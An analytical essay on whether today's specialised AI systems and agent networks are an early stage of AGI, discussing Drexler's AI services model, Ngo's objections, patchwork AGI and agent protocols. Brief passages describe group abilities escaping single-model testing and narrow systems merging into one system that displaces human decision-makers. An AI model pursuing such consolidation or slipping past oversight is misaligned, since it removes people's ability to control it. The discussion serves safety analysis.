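# Are today's specialised AI systems the first stage of artificial general intelligence?

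## The claim and what it would take to be true

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual tasks people can do. The physicist Mark Gubrud used the phrase in 1997, and it caught on after the AI researcher Ben Goertzel made it the title of an edited book in 2005. Goertzel (2023) recounts in *Generative AI vs. AGI* that he and his contributors learned of Gubrud's use only later. The founders of AI aimed at human-like general intelligence in the 1950s, but almost every system their successors put to practical use did only one job.

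In *The gathering swarm*, an essay on the Bank of England's staff blog, Gharbawi (2025) thinks it more plausible that AGI will form out of many narrow AI programs as they work on one another's results than that somebody will build it as a single machine. Most people who discuss AGI picture the single machine. If Gharbawi is right, today's AI systems might already be the first stage of AGI.

### The terms

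A specialised (or narrow) system performs well only on one task or a small family of tasks. Chess engines are the usual example, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) also classes self-driving cars as narrow. Goertzel's practical sign of narrowness is that, after a small change in the task or setting, people generally have to reprogram or reconfigure the system to get it working well again.

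A general-purpose model is a single trained model that people use for many unrelated tasks. Examples include the large language models behind chatbots, which learn from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) calls "general-purpose" "a much weaker concept" than AGI, since a model can be useful for many tasks and still fail at many that people find easy.

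An agent is an AI system, usually a model with tools and memory, that takes a series of actions towards a goal. Under Bengio and colleagues' definition, it does so with little or no human oversight and may hand tasks to other agents. An orchestrator is a program or model that splits a task, assigns the parts to agents and combines the results.

A model's harness is the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions, and it can greatly affect how well the model performs. In 2026 the testing organisation ARC Prize ran OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar environments without written instructions. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7% in a standard harness and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning state between requests. So it is a little unclear what counts as "one system", even for a single model.

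Bootstrapping is a process in which a system uses its present abilities to develop greater ones. The Go program AlphaGo Zero is a clear example. According to Scientific American, it used no human games, played itself millions of times, and within days could beat the earlier versions that had beaten the best human players. It remained a Go program, so bootstrapping can make a system much better without making it more general.

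Specialised systems can call on one another to meet a request that none of them could meet alone. Suppose someone asks a phone aloud for the quickest way to a pharmacy that is still open. A speech recogniser turns the sound into text. A search service finds pharmacies and their opening hours, a routing program computes routes to them, and a traffic model estimates how long each route will take. A speech synthesiser then reads out the answer.

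### Two definitions and their verdicts

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Distributional AGI Safety*, a Google DeepMind paper by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), defines it as a general-purpose system "capable of performing any task that humans can routinely perform". A system could meet either definition without meeting the other.

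A machine that did the paid work of accountants, programmers, lawyers and most other occupations better than people do would be AGI by OpenAI's definition, because most paid work is enough. If it could not pick up a new card game or settle a quarrel between two children, it would not be AGI by Tomašev and colleagues' definition, because people do those things routinely. A machine that matched an ordinary adult at everything ordinary adults do, but surpassed nobody at anything, would meet Tomašev and colleagues' definition but not OpenAI's.

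The choice of definition matters because real results are uneven. 吴 (2026), in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, reports that Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics test, but 41.4% on AutomationBench, which is closer to real office procedures. The second score is enough to rule Astra out if AGI must be able to do "any task". If the standard is economically valuable work, someone has to judge how much of that work resembles each test. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, found no public evidence that Astra was superior at most of it. AGI Society pointed out that neither OpenAI's president nor Nvidia's chief executive specified a definition or a test when they spoke of AGI's arrival that September.

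OpenAI's plural, "systems", is also ambiguous. It could mean that each system must outperform people at most valuable work, or that many systems may divide the work among them. On the second reading, a large enough collection of specialised programs could be AGI by definition, provided it ran itself. Tomašev and colleagues define AGI as one system, but a page later they describe it as a "state of affairs", a mature economy of agents. Some of the disagreement about whether AGI can be a network is about what counts as a "system".

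### The argument, step by step

The gradual-emergence view is the view that AGI forms by degrees out of existing systems and their interaction. The argument from that view to the claim that AGI has already begun has six steps:

1. Today's AI systems are specialised.
2. They interact more and more.
3. Their interaction produces abilities that no part has.
4. Those abilities become broad enough to count as general.
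5. The process feeds its own growth.
6. So AGI has already begun.

One language model can do many unrelated things, so the premise that today's systems are specialised is less certain than it looks. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that "We got AGI when we started to have language." If he is right, AGI may well be here, but not for the reason given in the argument above.

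AI systems are plausibly interacting more and more, but people tend to cite the wrong evidence for it. Bengio and colleagues report that the deployment of agents rose sharply in 2025 and kept rising into 2026. That doesn't show that agents interact more, because a million agents could each serve one customer and never exchange a message.

On a weak reading, step 3, about new abilities, says only that a whole system can do things none of its components can. This is nearly trivial, since the phone finds the pharmacy and no component could, just as a car drives and no part of it does. The strong reading requires a collective gain, meaning that a group of agents does better than its best member working alone. Experiments would have to test this, and the answer may differ from task to task. Gharbawi's support for the step comes largely from nature. Ants coordinate by leaving scent trails, with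 no ant in charge, and no single neuron is intelligent. These cases show that a whole can be far cleverer than its parts, but not that connecting parts is enough. Natural selection spent a very long time fitting ants and neurons to work together, and many things, such as cars in traffic, interact without becoming any cleverer as a group.

Most of the difficulty is in step 4, breadth. Adding a restaurant finder to the phone lets it do one more thing, but the phone still fails at any request that no component covers until an engineer adds the missing piece. This is Goertzel's sign of narrowness, applied to a whole network. A general system would have to cope with tasks that nobody had provided for. Eric Drexler's AI services model, which describes general intelligence as a growing set of AI services, addresses this by including a service that makes new services. Tomašev and colleagues propose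 that a network qualifies as a general intelligence when it routinely solves tasks that none of its agents can solve alone, across enough cognitive domains to reach "a general-intelligence threshold". They don't say where the threshold lies, so their test still depends on how general intelligence is defined.

The claim that the process feeds its own growth also comes in stronger and weaker forms. The extreme form is I. J. Good's "intelligence explosion", in which a machine able to rewrite itself makes ever more capable successors. Tomašev and colleagues rely on a more ordinary one. A frontier model is too expensive for most tasks, so demand leads to cheaper specialised agents and, with them, better ways to route work among them. The argument doesn't strictly need this step, since people could keep adding parts by hand until the network was general, but growth would then last only as long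 as they continued.

Two of the most explicit statements of this route to AGI stop short of its conclusion. Gharbawi calls the internet, with its countless bots and services, a "proto-ecosystem", but concedes that his examples of distributed systems lack the agency and intentionality that general intelligence needs. Tomašev and colleagues say that their framework concerns a future large-scale network, not the present one. They call the general ability of such a network patchwork AGI and present it as a hypothesis. Others have gone further. The AI researcher Yann LeCun told a *Financial Times* summit in 2025 that AGI would come gradually and that some of it had already started, according to Morris (2025), in *Why Some AI Leaders Say Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*. Axios reported in *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) that by August 2026 the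 architects of frontier AI increasingly believed they had passed the point of no return. But the claim that AGI has begun to form this way is different from the claim that it could, and steps 1 to 5 support the first only if today's systems are related in the right way to whatever comes later.

### The creation-event view

On the creation-event view, AGI begins when somebody builds a particular system with a new kind of ability, and everything before that is at most preparation. This view rests on what Goertzel calls the "core AGI hypothesis", which holds that creating a system with broad scope and strong generalisation is qualitatively different from creating a narrow one. If the hypothesis is true, a network of narrow systems could keep growing without ever becoming general.

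In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), the safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues from the human brain. Its design has to fit into a rather small genome, and evolution changed little between chimpanzees and people. Yet humans invented farming, science and rockets with that same design, and someone who wants to do industrial design can work out how without a new kind of brain. Byrnes infers that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", that language models lack it, and that somebody will eventually find it. A system with that core would not need a separate component for each kind of work, so he sees a patchwork of specialised systems as a laborious substitute for it.

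This is a serious argument, and the brain shows that a compact and very general learner is possible, but such a learner may not be the only way to achieve generality. Byrnes believes language models will never achieve it, though he says he won't argue for that belief in that essay. The test he names is whether an AI can write a business plan, found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue with no human help.

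The evidence from 2026 is mixed. 虎嗅网's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) reports that Astra worked for days on tasks spanning several occupations, produced machine-checkable proofs and invented its own notation in unfamiliar environments. This counts against the view that such models can only rework what they have seen. But Astra discarded the notation after each use and accumulated nothing from task to task, which is close to the weakness Byrnes would predict. The same article describes a small AI-managed shop in San Francisco that fell behind on its rent and lost $62,000 in four months.

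### Three questions that come apart

Whether AGI is one system or many, whether the change is gradual or sudden, and whether anyone can date its arrival are separate questions. Musser recalls that, in the films, HAL 9000 went into operation on January 12, 1992, and Skynet became "a new order of intelligence" on August 29, 1997. Each is a single machine that arrives suddenly on a known date. People who think AGI will emerge gradually tend to expect many systems and no clear arrival date.

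A freight company might have a network of five hundred specialised agents. Its engineers add agents for years, and each month the network handles a few more kinds of work. Although the change is gradual and involves many systems, people could still date the moment the network became general, just as a child grows up gradually but comes of age on a particular birthday. They could do so only if someone had set a pass mark beforehand.

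The engineers might instead install a better orchestrator over a weekend, so that on Monday the same five hundred agents can do nearly anything a clerk can. The change is then sudden, though it still involves many systems. Tomašev and colleagues allow for both gradual and sudden change. If the company tests the network that Monday, it can date the change. If nobody notices for a year and the records are gone, the change was still sudden, but no one can say when it happened. Every version of the story also works with one model, retrained every night, in place of the five hundred agents, so all eight combinations are possible.

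Evidence on one question therefore seldom settles another. Smooth progress would not show whether AGI will be a network, and LeCun's remark that AGI will come gradually is compatible with its being one model.

### An early stage or a forerunner

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus objected long ago to treating every advance in AI as a first step towards general intelligence. Mitchell (2021) revives the objection in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* and quotes Dreyfus's brother Stuart, who said it was like claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Bauschard offers a more favourable comparison, that the first smartphone lacked most features of today's phones and still began the smartphone era. It is hard to know which comparison fits AI. The first smartphone was already a smartphone, but whether today's specialised systems are already a form of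 general intelligence is in dispute.

Three conditions seem to separate an early stage from a mere forerunner. They are this text's own proposal and not an established test:

1. Survival: the parts of the earlier system survive into the later one.
2. Causation: the earlier system helps to cause the later one.
3. Continuity: nobody has to make a separate invention in between.

A village that grows into a city meets all three conditions. Its streets remain, its market draws the settlers who build the rest, and nobody has to found the city a second time. The horse-drawn carriage shows why continuity is one of the conditions. Cars kept its wheels, axles and brakes, and coachbuilders helped make the first ones. But somebody still had to invent the engine, so we call the carriage a forerunner of the car rather than its first stage.

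If Byrnes is right about AI, the claim fails on survival and continuity. He expects language models to help researchers find the new kind of AI, but only in the way that Google or PyTorch, a software library for building neural networks, helps them. In an early 2026 interview with Liron, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, he weakened even the causal link, saying that expertise in aeroplane design doesn't necessarily help anyone build better rockets. Goertzel's position is more borderline. He thought in 2023 that language models could form a significant part of an AGI that also incorporated other ideas. That would give survival and causation without continuity, as with the carriage.

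All progress involves inventions of some sort, so "separate invention" here means an idea without which progress would stall, even with more agents, better routing among them and further training by known methods. A new learning algorithm would count if people had to find it independently, but a better orchestrator that gets more out of existing models would not. If the agents found the algorithm themselves, continuity would hold, because the invention would come out of the process. Survival might still fail if the new system contained nothing of the agents that made it, since they would then be more like its makers than its early stage. Byrnes considers a version of this possibility and thinks it unlikely. He adds that he isn't sure he would care, because he is worried about the world after the new system exists.

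Nobody can fully check these conditions in 2026, because survival and continuity both depend on what AGI turns out to be made of. "AGI has already begun" is therefore partly a prediction, though it is worded as a report. Similarly, people in 1618 could see that a war had started in Bohemia, but could not have known that it would become the Thirty Years' War. Researchers can already examine whether networks of existing agents gain abilities that their best members lack, and whether those abilities keep widening without a new kind of component.

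## Making a new specialised service for each task

When a network of specialised systems lacks a component that a request needs, someone has to build it. Eric Drexler thinks that AI can increasingly do this building too. *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), his report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, describes a route to general intelligence that doesn't require anyone to build a generally intelligent machine. He was writing against a common picture of AGI as a single agent that improves itself until it far surpasses people.

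### Drexler's argument

Drexler starts by describing how researchers and engineers design AI systems, gather data, and train, test and release the systems. This work consists of many loosely connected tasks, such as inventing training algorithms, writing benchmarks and designing chips, and none of them requires someone who can do everything.

He then turns to the finished systems, which provide services. A service is a task that a system performs for a person or another program, within limits on time and resources. A service bounded in this way can still draw on very broad knowledge. A translation system, for example, may need to know a good deal of history and chemistry to translate a text well, but it doesn't need to plan beyond the end of the text.

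If AI can eventually take over any human task, piece by piece, then it can eventually take over the tasks of AI research and development, including making a new AI service when somebody asks for it. A set of services that includes one for making new services can therefore grow to cover any task, although each service does only its own job. Drexler calls the limiting case "comprehensive AI services". In a 2018 talk, also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, he said that "comprehensive" serves the same purpose as "general" in AGI.

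The deduction depends mostly on its opening supposition, that AI can come to do every task. Someone who doubts that AI could ever settle a quarrel between two children has no reason to think that a service for making services would help. The deduction does show that if the supposition is true, no single system has to do every task.

No system in this process has to rewrite itself. A system that builds a better translator doesn't change itself. If it builds a better system for building services, the whole set of services improves faster from then on. This recursive improvement happens across the set rather than inside one machine.

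In 2019 only parts of the service of making services existed. Researchers had used reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, to search for better neural network designs, and Drexler said these searches already beat human designers. But people still had to define what each search could consider, and Drexler expected fundamental innovations to depend on human insight "for some time to come". This is a problem for anyone using his model to argue that AGI has already begun, because the continuity condition rules out a separate invention on the way. His model allows for a path without such an invention but does not guarantee it.

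### Learning and competence

Drexler distinguishes two meanings of "intelligent" in reply to the objection that it seems odd to call a collection of narrow tools intelligent just because it comes with a way to make new ones. We call a child intelligent because she learns quickly, even though she can do little yet. An expert counts as intelligent because he solves hard problems, and he would still count if a drug stopped him from forming new long-term memories.

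Learning and competence go together in people, but AI developers routinely separate them. They train a model, freeze its weights and release copies, which can do their jobs for years without learning anything. Unlike a person, a copy can also gain a skill by downloading it.

The separation lets developers pool experience. N machines doing similar work gather a given amount of experience in 1/N of the time one machine would need, and the cost of training is split equally among them. If a thousand cars each drive for an hour, developers get a thousand hours of driving to train on, and every car benefits from the next version of the software. If developers correct each new error as soon as one car makes it, any particular car has only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of being that car.

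Drexler equates general intelligence with an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities. On this view, the generality is in the process that makes the systems. For example, the process that produced a competent translation system can go on to produce one that plays chess or gives tax advice, even though the translation system itself learns nothing.

By this definition, the AI industry of 2019, including its engineers, would count as a general intelligence, because it could already develop new AI capabilities without any obvious limit. It would hardly be an artificial one, since the process is artificial only to the degree that AI does the developing. Speed also matters. A set of services might have to build a new service before it could play an unfamiliar card game, whereas people can learn the game at the table in ten minutes. Few would deny that the set was general if it also needed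 only ten minutes, but few would call it AGI if it needed a year and a hundred engineers.

### One request, from specification to service

Suppose an association of beekeepers wants a phone app that listens to a hive and warns the keeper when the colony is about to swarm, which means the queen and about half the bees will leave. No existing service can do this. Drexler lists the stages of developing a new one: defining its function, designing and building it, testing it, deploying it, collecting feedback, and upgrading it.

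A service for interpreting requests first asks the association how much warning the keepers need and whether they would rather miss a swarm or have a false alarm. The system can suggest answers from a model of what people usually approve of, but the beekeepers decide, knowing that they lose half a colony when they miss a swarm and an afternoon when the alarm is false. They settle on two days' notice, detection of at least eight swarms in ten, and no more than one false alarm per hive each season. They also specify that the app may use the microphone only while the app is open.

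The development services then search for recordings of hives to use as data and find very few, so people have to make some. Members put microphones in 400 hives and note which colonies swarm, and by the end of spring 60 have. More computing power would not have made this any quicker, because the members had to wait for the bees to swarm.

Training may need no people. A design service takes an existing network that recognises birdsong, trains it further on the hive recordings, tries a few hundred variants and keeps the best. This fits Drexler's account of development, in which builders combine fairly generic components with task-specific data and measures of success.

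A separate service then tests the candidate on hives that weren't used in training. The candidate detects nine in ten swarms in quiet gardens but only half of those beside a main road. Another service, which only looks for faults, finds that a tractor sets off the alarm. The design service trains a new version with traffic and tractor noise mixed in, and it passes. Somebody at the association listens to a few of the remaining mistakes and approves the release.

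Three thousand members download the app. Their copies do not learn, but the development services use members' recordings and complaints to prepare a better version over the winter. The following year the association asks for a service that counts parasitic mites in photographs of bees. The same development services repeat the same stages with different data, and the listening app does not change. The set of services can now do two more tasks, although neither new service could do the other's.

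Drexler distinguishes three ways people can be involved in development. They participate when they do some of the work themselves, which can slow development down. They guide it when they set its aims and judge its results, and they monitor it when they watch for trouble so they can step in. The beekeepers guided the work when they weighed missed swarms against false alarms and approved the release. They participated when they recorded the hives, which took longer than everything else combined. Someone should also monitor what the app does with sounds from 3,000 gardens.

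Drexler expected human work to shift from technical implementation towards describing tasks and judging results. He thought people could guide and monitor basic research on better algorithms from outside without delaying it. He treated applications separately because they act directly on the world and often need a lot of human involvement. The bee example suggests another reason to separate them, because some data can be collected only as fast as events in the world produce it.

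The beekeepers' request was also easy to put limits on. This would have been much harder if they had asked for a system to run their hives for ten years and keep the business alive.

### Ngo's objections

The AI researcher Richard Ngo pressed this point in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), which appeared the same month as the report. He had discussed the model with Drexler several times and accepted a good deal of it. He was broadly sympathetic to the claim that services would be able to replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman AGI. His main doubt was whether bounded services could compete with a unified agent on complex work.

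Ngo argued that many complex tasks do not divide neatly. To write his essay, for example, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind most of the time. That impression drew on conversations, reading and background knowledge, and it kept changing as he wrote. He could not see how one service would hold such an understanding and pass it to another that did the writing. He accepted that an AGI might well have parts, but he thought that parts which people had specified, or could even understand, would be less competitive than parts that emerged from training the whole system at once. He also saw no use in calling any useful piece of computation a service, since each lobe of the human brain would then be one.

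Drexler objected to training one system to do everything because such training needs a measure of success, and he could see no sensible one that covered tasks as different as witty conversation, driving and AI research. He also argued that specialised parts can make a system more robust. A model trained only on road data will have few examples of a child running after a ball, but a model of human behaviour trained partly on playground data will have many, and a self-driving car can use that model too.

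Later developments have weakened the argument about rewards. Large language models are first trained on a single objective, predicting the next piece of text, and this has given them a fair command of both organic chemistry and ancient Greek, though it hasn't taught them to play tennis. The playground argument has held up better, but a broad model that has learned about playgrounds can also use that knowledge when driving.

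Ngo next objected that people use mostly the same mental faculties for most of what they do, and that if many services need similar faculties, it may be more efficient to merge them, especially if the merged system can pick up new tasks as fast as people can. Such a system might learn to recognise a swarm from a keeper's explanation and a few recordings, so the association would not need its 400 microphones. Ngo thought it would be AGI of the usual kind and no longer a service in Drexler's sense.

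Drexler had said in 2018 that general learning algorithms were very plausible and that developers would build them into the process of making services. This answer saves his model but weakens it, because the model would then depend mostly on the fast learner, which sounds much like the "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that Steven Byrnes expects. If people have to invent that learner separately, Drexler's services are forerunners after all.

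Something also has to combine the services for each new job, and Ngo raised the problem of long, open-ended work in discussing this step. An overseer that could allocate services to any task would need a broad understanding of the world. It would probably have to carry out and monitor plans over arbitrarily long periods too, so it is hard to see how it could be bounded. Ngo guessed that Drexler would also divide the overseer into bounded services. In that case, he wrote, the real disagreement was about how well the divided version could compete.

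Drexler's later answer, in *Framework for a Hypercapable World* (2026), draws on how human institutions handle large projects. Some teams propose plans, decision-makers choose among them, and other units carry out limited tasks on limited budgets. Monitors report problems, and the planners revise the plans. Institutions can send spacecraft to the Moon this way without any one person understanding the whole project. He thinks AI systems could fill most of these roles, with people choosing among the plans.

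The Moon landings are good evidence that a long project can consist of bounded tasks and needs no single mind to run it. They are much weaker evidence that specialised services would be enough, because everyone who works at a space agency is a general intelligence. When a valve freezes in a way no manual covers, an engineer can work out whom to ask and follow the answer.

Ngo also doubted that people would keep their roles, since a company has no reason to keep a chief executive who cannot improve on an AI's advice. The narrow systems might then merge into a single system with a goal such as "maximise shareholder value". Drexler agreed that this was dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats. So AGI might begin as many systems and become, for practical purposes, one. Overall, Ngo thought the model might describe the early steps towards AGI well but the later period badly.

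### After language models

OpenAI published its first paper on the language model GPT-2 a month after Drexler's report. In 2023, Drexler admitted that he had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, whereas a single general technology now translated, summarised, answered medical questions and wrote code. This significantly weakened his argument that a unified AGI would be more complex than a set of services, though he did not think it decisive. He also thought that general agents might be easier to build than he had supposed. But people were still using the models in limited roles, set up with extra training or written instructions, and he concluded that general ability makes specialised systems easier to produce. Barnett (2023), in *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, complained that the report had neglected such models. Whether the models refute the report is still disputed.

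After this change, one language model with different instructions for each task might interpret the request in the beekeepers' project, design the network and look for faults in it. These would still be separate services, but the same system would provide them all. Drexler's model can accommodate this because in 2019 he advised readers to think about services and not about what is inside them. For the same reason, his model is less informative about whether AGI will be one system or many.

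Drexler (2025) gives an economic argument for using many systems in *Orchestrating Intelligence*. The computation needed to train a model is roughly proportional to its number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) multiplied by the amount of training text. The best amount of text grows in proportion to the number of parameters, so the computation grows with the square of the model's size. A model a tenth as large needs about a hundredth as much. The computation used to train one model of 500 billion parameters could therefore train 100 models of 50 billion, or 10,000 of 5 billion. Together the smaller models would have 10 or 100 times as many parameters as the large one, and Drexler estimates they would do 10 to 100 times as much work per dollar.

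The arithmetic is right, but the extra parameters are useful only if the models store different knowledge in them. By the same rule, each of the 10,000 small models would train on a hundredth as much text as the large one, or a hundred times as much in all. Unless developers find that much more text, the models will train on much of the same material and store much of the same knowledge. Each model also has to use some of its capacity for basic language skills. Drexler acknowledges that specialised models also need experts to choose the data and check the results, and somebody to coordinate the models afterwards. He blames the limited results so far on this extra work, which he expects AI assistance to reduce.

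He gives two examples from 2025. Biomni, which a Stanford group built for biomedical research, uses a language model to direct 150 specialised tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. An AI agent helped assemble this collection. NovelSeek, from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, is a group of agents that develops training methods and model designs for particular scientific tasks. NovelSeek comes close to being a service that makes other services, though only within science.

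Drexler now says that generality is becoming a speciality. He expects large models to interpret requests, keep track of the context and decide which specialist to call, while smaller models do most of the detailed work. This is a real change from 2019, when general ability was supposed to belong to the whole set of services rather than to any one of them. The coordinator looks a lot like Ngo's overseer, because it may be poor at chemistry but has to interpret nearly any request well enough to choose the right specialist.

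### Whether multi-component systems have become dominant

In January 2026 Drexler wrote that compound AI systems, which have several components, "have become dominant". He supports this with a footnote quoting Berkeley AI Research, which said in February 2024 that the best results were "increasingly obtained by compound systems with multiple components". Compound systems could produce a growing share of the best results without being dominant, and a remark from early 2024 cannot show what happened over the next two years. *Orchestrating Intelligence* contains a longer account of how companies were adopting such systems, but an AI model wrote that account, Drexler did not verify it, and readers are told there not to cite it as fact. Neither essay gives the share of AI use, spending or results that compound systems account for.

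Whether the other evidence supports Drexler depends on what counts as a component. If a search tool or a memory counts, he may well be right, since most agents are models with tools, and Bengio and colleagues found that agent deployment was rising sharply. The software around a model can also make a large difference to its performance, as it did for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3.

But Astra is a general-purpose model, and the adapter that raised its score did not add a specialist. A system might also have a thousand components that are all copies of one model. Evidence that differently specialised models were doing most of the work together would support the AI services model much more strongly, but Drexler does not provide it. The statement is plausible for models with tools but unconfirmed for teams of specialists.

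### Where the predictions differ

Much of what has happened in AI fits both Drexler's model and the creation-event view. Someone who thinks AGI requires a new kind of system can accept that useful services will multiply in the meantime, and that they will be very good at some tasks and very bad at others.

The two views differ more clearly on how much human effort each new service will take. If Drexler is right, the effort of covering an unfamiliar task should keep falling, through familiar kinds of improvement, until almost none is needed. On the creation-event view, it should fall for tasks like the beekeepers' app, where people can collect examples and define success, but not for tasks where the system has to work out something new as it goes along, such as founding and growing a company, the test Byrnes proposes.

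Drexler expected high-level services to come before any powerful general agent, and he recommended watching the automation of AI research as an early sign of acceleration. But if Byrnes is right, the decisive discovery could come while people are still doing most of the thinking.

Finally, they disagree about what will happen if somebody builds a unified general agent. Drexler expected it to arrive in a world that already had services of comparable ability, and to offer little that they could not. Byrnes thinks people would then have little reason to keep building a separate service for each task. Ngo is closer to Byrnes, since he expected unified agents to overtake the services eventually because of their more efficient internal structure. The beekeepers could test this on a small scale. The creation-event view will have proved right in their case if development services can produce a new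 app in an afternoon and no combination of apps can manage the hives for a whole year, but a single new system then learns to do it by working beside a keeper for a week.

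## Dividing tasks among specialised agents

In Drexler's model, the system becomes more general as its services make new services. Tomašev and colleagues focus more on what existing agents could do together. Their patchwork AGI hypothesis, published in December 2025, is that general ability may first appear in a network of agents, none of which has it alone. They see this as a safety problem because developers mostly test and correct models one at a time, so they could miss an ability that only the group has.

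### How a patchwork would work

The agents need complementary skills. They also have to find one another, hand over parts of a task and put the results back together.

Differences in skill come partly from training data and tools, and partly from the harness. An engineer who builds a harness for tax work may build in the order in which an accountant checks things. This helps with tax but can hinder everything else, so two agents that run the same model can be good at different jobs.

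When an agent receives a task it does badly, it passes the task to the agent with the most skill or the right tools. If no agent is good enough, the agents can split the task further, restate it or work on it together. Tomašev and colleagues expect this to get round the limits of any single system, such as its context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once.

The network could be organised like a firm, with an orchestrator assigning the work, or like a market, where agents buy skills from one another and prices guide their choices. The network might not need an orchestrator. The van der Schaar Lab, an academic machine-learning group, envisions a similar network of agents that discover one another and trade services. These agents would range from personal assistants to "super-agents" that represent governments and national healthcare systems.

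Tomašev and colleagues think groups of agents have some advantages over groups of people. Agents can exchange information much faster, and a coordinator can deal with every member directly instead of through layers of managers. The agents may also be copies of one model, which makes them less likely to pursue conflicting goals. But copies of one model have the same knowledge and blind spots, so they can complement one another only through their tools and instructions.

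### The financial report

The paper's main example is a financial analysis. Agent A, the orchestrator, receives the request and asks agent B for data. B searches and returns market news and company filings. Agent C, which specialises in reading documents, extracts the important figures from the filings, such as revenue and net income. Agent D, which can run code, analyses the trends using C's figures and the market news. A then combines everything into a summary.

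Tomašev and colleagues conclude that the group can do financial analysis although no single member can. This is true of the agents they describe, but only because each has a different tool. A single agent with the search engine, the document reader and the ability to run code might well write the report alone. The example therefore supports only the weak reading of step 3, that a whole can do things its components can't. Showing a collective gain would take an experiment in which the four agents beat the best single agent equipped with all the same tools.

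Splitting up the tools can still make sense, because a model has to read a description of each tool it might use, and these descriptions take up room in its context window. The Agentic AI Foundation, which looks after several standards for agents, has published a reply to complaints about this, in which a developer blames software that loads every tool at once. The coding agent Claude Code now searches for the tools it needs instead. This reduces the problem for a single agent, and so weakens the case for using four.

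Single models have also passed another limit described in the paper. Tomašev and colleagues wrote that most models could not yet manage software tasks that would take a person three hours. By the following autumn, GPT-6 Astra was working for days at a time.

A has the least specialised job in the example. It has to know that a financial report needs filings, that another agent must extract figures from them, and that the figures mean little without market news. If C reads thousands as millions, D will calculate a trend from the wrong numbers, and only A is placed to notice that the revenue is far too large for a chain of bakeries. If the client then asks whether the finance director is hiding something, A must work out which agents could help, although nobody designed the group for that question. A has to understand more when the other agents understand less, which is the difficulty Ngo raised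 about Drexler's overseer.

### The cost argument

Tomašev and colleagues expect such networks to grow partly because cheap specialists can replace an expensive frontier model on most tasks. The following example uses invented prices.

An insurance company receives 10,000 letters a month. A frontier model can handle any letter for 50 cents. A small model trained on old claims can handle a routine letter for 2 cents, and nine letters in ten are routine. A router, a program that decides which model handles each letter, costs 1 cent a letter.

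The company pays $5,000 a month if the frontier model handles all 10,000 letters. With the router, it pays $780: $100 for the routing, $180 for the 9,000 routine letters and $500 for the remaining 1,000. It saves $4,220 a month, so a specialist that cost $20,000 to build pays for itself in about five months.

Suppose the price of the frontier model then falls to 5 cents a letter. Using it for everything would cost $500 a month, against $330 with the router and the specialist. At a saving of $170 a month, the company would need almost ten years to recover its $20,000. Tomašev and colleagues anticipate this and reply that custom models may still be slightly cheaper to run. The specialist is cheaper to run in this example, but the saving doesn't justify building it unless building also becomes very cheap, as Drexler expects.

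If the specialist also mishandles 2% more of the routine letters than the frontier model would, the company has to correct another 180 letters a month. At $10 each, that costs $1,800. The savings from using the specialist would cover this at the frontier model's old price, but not at its new one.

The cost argument is a good reason to expect many specialised agents, but a weaker reason to expect that together they will cover every task. The company still sends 1,000 unusual letters to the frontier model, because no single kind is common enough to repay the cost of a specialist. Demand produces specialists for common tasks, but general intelligence is largely the ability to cope with uncommon ones. In this example, that ability comes from a general-purpose model that was in the network from the start.

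Tomašev and colleagues could answer that agents can break an uncommon task into common ones. For the llama claim, it may well work to have one agent check the policy's terms on animals and another find out what the dress was worth. But some agent has to see that the claim can be divided this way, and that is again the orchestrator's job. If the orchestrator needs general intelligence to do it, then one member of the network is itself an AGI, and the network is not a patchwork.

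### Shared protocols

Agents from different makers can divide work only if they can exchange messages. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026), engineers in finance and supply chains kept having to write custom code for each pair of agents built on different frameworks. Fifty agents make 1,225 possible pairs, but if all fifty follow a shared standard, or protocol, engineers adapt each agent only once. Tomašev and colleagues think the spread of such protocols may matter as much as better agents.

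Google launched a protocol called Agent2Agent (A2A) in April 2025. An agent's developers publish an "agent card", a structured description of what the agent can do and how to reach it. Other agents can read the card and send tasks without a person arranging the handover. In the financial example, A could use the cards to find D, which runs code, then send it the figures and get an analysis back, even if another company had built D. The two agents don't share their internal memory, so A has to include everything D needs in the request.

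Since March 2026, developers have been able to sign agent cards cryptographically. A signature helps to show whose card it is, but it doesn't show that the agent is good at what the card lists. A network meant to send each task to the most skilled agent needs a record of how well agents have done. Tomašev and colleagues propose reputation systems for this, along with deposits that agents would forfeit for malicious or negligent work.

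The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reports that support for A2A grew from more than 50 organisations to more than 150 in the protocol's first year. More than 60 organisations support a related protocol that lets agents make payments. Companies already use A2A in their products. For example, Celia, the assistant in Huawei's operating system, can use it to hand a long task to an agent inside an app.

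The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, connects models to tools and data. An MCP server provides a list of tools. The model picks one and sends its name with the necessary inputs, and the server returns the result. A single request can lead to several of these calls. If someone asks ChatGPT for help preparing for a meeting, it may check a calendar, search Slack messages and emails, and read documents in Google Drive.

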